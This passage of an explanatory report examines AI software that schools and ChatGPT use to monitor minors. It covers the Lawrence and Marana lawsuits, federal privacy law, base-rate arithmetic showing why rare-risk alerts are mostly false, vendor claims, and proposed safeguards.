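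In the same ruling, Vratil found that the district had broken the Kansas Open Records Act, as Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law* reports. In October 2025 the students had asked for contracts and emails about the change of vendor. The district said the request could involve about 10,000 documents and cost almost $13,000, and months later it still hadn't produced anything. In June Vratil found that it hadn't acted in good faith, and in July she ordered it to pay $112,425 in legal fees and $1,055 in costs, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*. That is more than twice the $53,000 the district had agreed to pay Gaggle for the 2024–25 school year.

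The award is a penalty for how the district handled records. No judge has yet decided whether the monitoring was illegal. A jury trial is due in January 2027, according to Schneider's *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (2026).

The outcome is hard to predict. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *New Jersey v. T.L.O.*, a school's search has to be justified at the start and reasonable in scope, and courts have split on what this means for digital monitoring. Cai contrasts one decision that allowed a school to scan emails on its own servers, because students had notice, with another that recognized a pupil's privacy in personal social media messages. Lawrence will presumably argue that students had notice and that it owns the accounts. The students can answer that the scanning covers everyone, all day, including at home, where the court that ruled on Aaron Ogletree's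 bedroom scan found privacy to be strongest.

### A deleted draft in Arizona

*Merrill v. Marana Unified School District* concerns the narrower question of whether a pupil who uses a school laptop at home is legally at school. N.M., a student at Marana High School, was at home before school one morning when his mother told him to talk to his English teacher about a bad grade. He opened his school laptop, started an email and amused himself by typing jokes and deleting them. In the last one he threatened to shoot up the school if he didn't get a better grade. He read it to his mother in a silly voice, deleted it and closed the computer.

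Gaggle had captured the draft. Within an hour the principal and a school police officer phoned his mother, according to the Star-Telegram's account of the complaint. She explained that it was a joke, and he had no disciplinary record, but the school suspended him. The family sued for violations of free speech and due process.

The principal's call is understandable. Nobody who receives a screenshot like that can ignore it, and a phone call is about the mildest way to check. The suspension is harder to defend, because by then the school knew the circumstances and that he hadn't sent the email to anyone.

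Schools have less power over speech off campus, so it matters where the student was. Under *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969), they may punish speech at school that causes substantial disruption. In *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021), the Supreme Court gave them less leeway off campus, partly because rules on speech both at school and elsewhere would cover everything a student says all day. The federal appeals court that covers Arizona allows schools to punish off-campus speech only if it has a sufficient connection to the school and poses a credible threat of violence.

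Marana argues that the school laptop and account put the student "on campus" wherever he was. EFF objects that pupils would then never be off campus, because the district monitors accounts around the clock with three different products. EFF's argument seems better, since the rule would make a student's protection depend on who owns the laptop, and the same joke typed on a family computer would have had more protection. A school could still respond to a real threat without the rule, because a credible threat of violence is punishable off campus too.

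The case was still open in September 2026, according to Education Next's *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron*. Education Next says the case is in state court, but EFF filed its brief in federal court.

### A lost records case in Texas

Outsiders elsewhere may not get a records order as the students in Kansas did. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, asked the Grapevine-Colleyville school district in Texas how it uses AI to monitor pupils' laptops and tablets. The district withheld key information, saying that state law exempted it from disclosure. The institute sued on March 12, 2025, and the trial court ruled for the district on March 12, 2026.

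Almost everything known about false alarms comes from records that districts released, so little evidence will come from states where districts can refuse to release them. Districts have a reason to keep their keywords secret, since pupils who saw the list could avoid using them. But districts could publish the number of alerts and the share that proved to be false alarms without that risk.

### What federal privacy law requires

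Three federal laws govern this monitoring, and none of them requires a vendor to measure how often its alerts are right.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) protects pupils' records in schools that take federal education money. A school normally needs a parent's consent to share them. It doesn't need consent to share them with a contractor that does work its own staff would otherwise do, as long as the school controls how the contractor uses the data. Monitoring companies rely on this exception. Parents can still ask to see their child's records and request corrections.

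The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information online from children under 13. Schools can consent on the parents' behalf for educational purposes, so Gaggle doesn't have to ask each family. COPPA doesn't protect most middle and high school pupils, because they are 13 or older.

The Federal Trade Commission tightened the COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies must have a written security programme and a written policy on how long they keep children's data, which they may not keep indefinitely. They need separate consent to pass data to others for purposes that aren't integral to the service. The rule also now counts biometric identifiers, such as face templates and voiceprints, as personal information. The Commission had proposed writing schools'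 power to consent into the rule but left it out, so that power still rests on older guidance.

For a monitoring company, the limit on keeping data may matter most. The company can probably justify keeping a ten-year-old's suicide note while the school is helping her, but it would have more trouble explaining why it needs a false alarm from years ago.

The Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) requires schools that get certain federal funds to block obscene material and monitor what minors do online. Lawrence cites it as a reason to keep using monitoring software. But under CIPA's own terms, schools don't have to track the internet use of identifiable people, so a district can comply without software that reads pupils' emails and reports them by name.

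Parents can complain to the government about violations of FERPA or COPPA, but neither law lets them sue. That helps explain why the students in Lawrence and Marana relied on the Constitution, which binds only public schools. Families who just want to opt out of monitoring have even fewer options. Lawrence addressed opting out on its page for parents, saying that the district owns the devices and accounts and may monitor any activity on them.

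## What better models would change in the monitoring of minors

Most of the recorded false alarms and missed faces come from software that is now several years old. AI models have since become much better at reading text and pictures, so a school that buys a new product can reasonably expect fewer mistakes, though how many fewer depends on what caused the earlier ones.

| Kind of failure | Example | Would a better model remove it? |
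|---|---|---|
| Bad measurement | Software can't find a dark-skinned student's face | Mostly, if the vendor installs the better model |
| Weak inference | Software labels a frowning pupil "confused" | Hardly, if it sees only a face; partly, if it reads text |
| Rarity | Nearly all pupils flagged as being in danger are safe | Only with a very large gain in specificity |
| Institutional practice | A school suspends a pupil over a joke he had deleted | No |

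### Faces, feelings and homework

Software that estimates age from a photo shows how fast bad measurement can improve. NIST tests it on "Challenge 25", the rule that shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for ID. NIST counts a false positive when the software estimates that a person younger than the threshold age is at or above it. Biometric Update reported that false positive rates on one set of photos ranged from 4.7% to 35.3% in May 2024. Two years later, the lowest rate was 1.7% and the gaps between demographic groups were shrinking, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

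Better models would help less with emotion inference, because people show the expected expression in only about a fifth of emotional episodes. Software that recognized all of those expressions would still miss the other episodes. Newer vision-language models may read expressions better, but they can't detect a feeling that the face doesn't show.

Writing gives a model more information. A language model can tell that an essay is about *Romeo and Juliet*, or that a pupil who is "gonna die" has just run a fitness test in Crocs. In Lawrence, homework set off more than 200 of about 1,200 alerts. If all of those were harmless and a better model had removed them, the share of non-issues would have fallen from almost two-thirds to about 60%. The model would probably also have recognized many of the jokes among the remaining alerts. But some sentences read the same whether the pupil is joking or in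 danger, and even a better model couldn't tell which by reading them.

### One million pupils, 100 of them in danger

Suppose a system watches one million pupils, 100 of whom are in danger, and detects 90 of them. Its usefulness then depends on how many of the other 999,900 pupils it flags by mistake.

| Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
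| 99% | 90 | about 10,000 | under 1% |
| 99.9% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 99.99% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 99.999% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

Even with 99% specificity, more than 99% of a system's alarms would be wrong because the cases it looks for are so rare. As in the exam example, perfect sensitivity would hardly help. If false alarms were cut to a hundredth, about half of the remaining alarms would be right. Better models therefore reduce the problem caused by rarity, but a gain that would be impressive in most other uses of AI is too small here.

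The result also depends on what counts as a real case. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that base rate, about 57% of alarms would be correct with a specificity of 99.9%. But the 0.15% figure covers users of all ages, and many people who write such things are not about to act on them. OpenAI says it has to "tolerate some false positives" to find a useful share of the real cases. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the base rate in the table.

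The table counts pupils, but the software classifies one message or document at a time. Suppose each pupil produces 3,000 items a year and the software wrongly flags one harmless item in 10,000. If the errors were independent, about 26% of pupils would have at least one false alarm within a year. To limit that to one pupil in 10,000, the software could wrongly flag only about one harmless item in 30 million. In practice the errors would cluster on pupils who write dark poetry or joke a lot, so fewer pupils would be flagged, but more often.

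Published tests of language models are far from these numbers. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) tested models trained on helpline calls. The model that used English translations found 16 of 18 high-risk calls and raised 6 false alarms among the other 42 calls. The Arabic model raised only 3 false alarms but missed 6 of the 18 high-risk calls. In that test, 73% of the English model's alarms were correct. With the same error rates among a million pupils, it would raise about 143,000 false alarms, and one alarm in 1,600 would be correct.

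That comparison underrates the model, because even the lower-risk calls came from people who had phoned a crisis line, and homework should be easier to distinguish from an emergency. The test was also tiny. Still, a school product would need a false-alarm rate over a thousand times lower to reach 99.99%. Work on adolescents' speech is less advanced. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Spontaneous Speech-Based Suicide Risk Detection* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that won a research challenge on identifying at-risk teenagers with 74% accuracy.

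A system can gain specificity by flagging only the pupils whom two checks both flag. If each check had a specificity of 99% and their mistakes were unrelated, both would flag only one safe pupil in 10,000. If each had a sensitivity of 90%, both would flag 81 of every 100 pupils in danger. But their mistakes would be related if both checks read the same ambiguous sentence. The second check needs new information, such as the pupil's other writing, which a vendor can get by collecting more data, or what a counsellor knows about her.

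### Language models in school alerts

Several school products now take context into account. Lightspeed Systems says its AI looks at the material around a worrying phrase before it flags anything. Its staff then review the pupil's web history, emails and chats and assign the alert one of four levels. Homework and harmless jokes go no further, a high-risk case leads to an email, and an imminent threat leads to a phone call. The school also gets a link to the pupil's browser history, and to their location history if the district has turned that on.

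ManagedMethods, which replaced Gaggle in Lawrence, announces in its *Product Update* a language model that writes a short explanation of why the software flagged something. The company promises fewer false positives, but it describes the explanation as coming after the flag. The explanation may save a counsellor time, and could also make a false alarm more convincing, which is a worry given how many fake alerts Duolingo's proctors accepted. iboss' *Student Safety & Risk Prevention* advertises AI that reads pupils' searches, keystrokes and conversations with chatbots.

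None of these product descriptions gives an error rate. The best public numbers come from Securly, another vendor, which analysed nearly 1.2 million exchanges between pupils and AI tools in more than 1,300 districts between December 2025 and February 2026. *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) reports that Securly flagged 2% of these exchanges, over 24,000, as possible signs of violence, cyberbullying or self-harm, compared with 0.4% of internet searches. That averages fewer than 20 flags per district over nearly twelve weeks, which most districts could probably review.

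One flagged pupil had asked an AI tool for help with an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts, and Securly revealed the pupil's identity to the district. Klein doesn't report how many of the 24,000 flags were correct. Pupils may confide more in a chatbot than in a search box, or the newer scanner may make more mistakes. Securly's chief executive said it was too early to explain the difference, and that the company has had many years to refine its scanning of searches.

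### Alerts and age checks in ChatGPT

Chatbot companies have begun to monitor minors without going through schools. In September 2025 OpenAI let parents link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. If its software detects signs that the teenager may harm themselves, a small team of trained reviewers examines the case and can alert the parent. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) accepts that some alerts will be false but argues that this is better than staying silent. The company was still working out when to contact the police or emergency services, for instance if a life is in imminent danger and it can't reach a parent.

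Parents can't read the conversations on a teen's linked account, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*. They now also get a notice if OpenAI bans the account over conversations about violence. In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, and said it was adding alerts about eating disorders.

OpenAI publishes no error rates for these alerts, but the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested them by having people pose as teenagers on accounts linked to a parent. One tester, playing a 13-year-old, spent 15 minutes talking about harming herself, according to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026). Another wrote about needing a plan to end her life. Neither conversation led to an alert, nor did others that lasted an hour.

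Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports no alerts on more than a dozen new accounts and alerts only on accounts with weeks of earlier sensitive conversations. With thirteen accounts and no alerts, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 0 to about 25%, so the system probably misses most sensitive conversations on new accounts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the findings. The figure of two alerts in 450 prompts is easy to misread because one conversation contains many prompts and would normally need only one alert.

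If alerts do depend on an account's history, OpenAI may have made them more specific but less sensitive. Waiting for a pattern would spare many families a false alarm, but it would fail a teenager who opens a new account during a crisis. OpenAI has said it is working on risks that only become clear over time. The Institute didn't measure false alarms, so its test can't show whether the tradeoff is worthwhile. The Institute gets some of its funding from the AI industry, including companies whose products it tests, and says it keeps editorial control.

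The protections also depend on knowing who is a minor. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the company estimates age from signals such as conversation topics, times of day the account is used and account age. At times the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million children. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, accounts registered to adults never switched to teen mode, even after the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

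ChatGPT's age detection also mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in teen mode and had to prove their age, in some cases with a selfie video or an official ID. OpenAI doesn't publish how often this happens. To protect minors, the company profiles every user whose age it hasn't verified.

### A flag in Canada that nobody passed on

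In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, injured about 25 and then killed herself in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI's software had flagged her account the previous June. Reviewers banned it but didn't tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy. The shooter later used a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

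The detection worked, at least the first time, but people then applied a reporting threshold that turned out to be too high. OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria, so a conversation no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account today.

The right threshold for reporting someone to the police is easier to choose in hindsight. A lower one will also send the police to people who were writing fiction or venting, and the company hasn't published how many of its reports turn out to be justified. A better model might have recognized that the 13-year-old in Tennessee was joking, but state law would still require schools to report every threat of mass violence to the police.

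### What improves and what gets worse

Better models would raise fewer false alarms. A counsellor who gets ten alerts a month, most of them real, will take each one more seriously than one who gets two hundred. Fewer strangers would also read pupils' essays and private messages. Some children will tell a chatbot what they have told nobody else, and a model that interprets those messages correctly could get them help weeks earlier.

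A chatbot can also respond without reporting anyone. Giving a helpline number to a teenager who was only joking does little harm, so a chatbot can reasonably react to weak signs. OpenAI says GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of hard test conversations about self-harm and suicide after an update in 2025, up from 77%. In a later test by the Youth AI Safety Institute, ChatGPT still failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that testers thought were warranted on teen accounts.

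The case against rests largely on how schools and companies would use a system that works. Human review is expensive, which limits how much anyone can monitor. If a model can do most of the reviewing, a district can afford to scan chats, keystrokes and perhaps voices, and to look for eating disorders, drug use or loneliness as well as suicide. Looking for more problems would offset some of the gain in accuracy. A system that raised 100 false alarms per million pupils in each of ten categories would raise 1,000 in all, as many as a system that looked only for suicide but had ten times the false alarm rate. Schools would also know far more about their pupils' private lives, even if every inference were correct.

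People also tend to trust a system that is usually right. At a specificity of 99.999%, nine alarms in ten would be real, and a principal who had seen nine real ones would have little reason to doubt the tenth. Wrongly flagging ten pupils is much better than wrongly flagging 10,000, but each of those ten would find it harder to be believed, especially if the software gave a fluent explanation for the alarm.

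How accurate an alarm needs to be depends on how the school responds to it. If 8% of alarms are right, a school has about eleven unnecessary conversations for each pupil it helps. Many parents would accept that if these were kind conversations with a counsellor, but eleven unnecessary police visits would be much harder to defend. A better model would mostly change how often the school has to choose between such responses.

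### From adult exam takers to children

The arithmetic of false alarms applies at any age, as does the evidence that reviewers accept alerts they should reject. The numbers differ from those in the earlier exam example, where 5% of students cheated. If one pupil in 10,000 is in danger, the base rate is 500 times lower. Software with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99% would be right in 72% of its exam flags, but in only about 0.5% of its alarms about pupils in danger.

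Errors in school monitoring can also do more harm than errors in proctoring. A missed cheater gets an undeserved grade, but a missed message may come from a child who dies, so it makes sense to accept more false alarms in monitoring. Yet a child who is wrongly flagged may face police or an involuntary psychiatric examination. School monitoring may also run day and night for years, whereas proctoring usually ends with the exam.

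Adults can avoid being monitored at home more easily than minors can, particularly now that large exam bodies are leaving remote testing. A teenager can unlink their ChatGPT account from a parent's, though ChatGPT notifies the parent. Pupils can't disconnect from their school's monitoring in the same way, and even a school may have trouble leaving a supplier. According to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026), Google said in November 2026 that pupils using its classroom software would lose access to its search engine unless their school system also accepted its AI. Chromebooks, which run Google's software, are in about 80% of American classrooms.

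Parents from eight states have sued to have Google's AI removed from its education products. One of their lawyers calls pupils "a captive audience" in Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026). Google says it gives schools control over the technology. No court has ruled on the suit, which concerns AI tools in general, but monitoring raises the same problem of consent. Districts have more power than families over which tools schools use. New York and Los Angeles, the two largest districts, announced one-year moratoriums on pupils' use of generative AI in September.

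### Proposed safeguards

Researchers, regulators and companies have proposed or adopted safeguards against different failures. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky ask how often alerts fail, how long they take to arrive and how many families have linked their accounts, and they want outsiders to test the system. O'Daffer and colleagues suggest that policymakers oversee the industry more closely because little is known about how well it works.

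| Safeguard | Who proposes or requires it | Failure it could have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Publish missed alerts and delays, and allow outside tests | Torney and Radesky | Parents relying on alerts that never came in tests |
| Review the thresholds regularly and report on referrals to the police | O’Leary, for OpenAI, after talks with Canadian ministers | The Tumbler Ridge account that nobody reported |
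| Consult the community and tell families about the software | The RAND researchers | A Durham teacher promising confidentiality without knowing about Gaggle |
| Require evidence beyond the alert itself | Duolingo's guidelines | Proctors upholding half of the fake alerts |
| Provide evidence of fairness that others can check | The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights | VU Amsterdam relying on a confidential audit |
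| Ban emotion inference from faces in education | The European Union | Cameras labelling pupils in class, as in Hangzhou |

Published error rates would probably do the most good, because districts could then compare products and drop the bad ones. The rates should cover both false alarms and missed cases, since a company can improve either figure by making the other worse. A district could collect the data itself by recording what staff concluded about each alert and having the vendor set aside a random sample of unflagged material for trained reviewers to check. The sample would have to be very large to contain even a few real cases, and pupils would lose some privacy.

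Most of these safeguards apply to the alert itself, and few let the pupil respond to it. In Marana, the school suspended the boy even though his mother had explained his joke. A more accurate scanner might well have flagged the same words. A rule that someone other than the principal must hear the pupil before any punishment would have given him a better chance of avoiding suspension.
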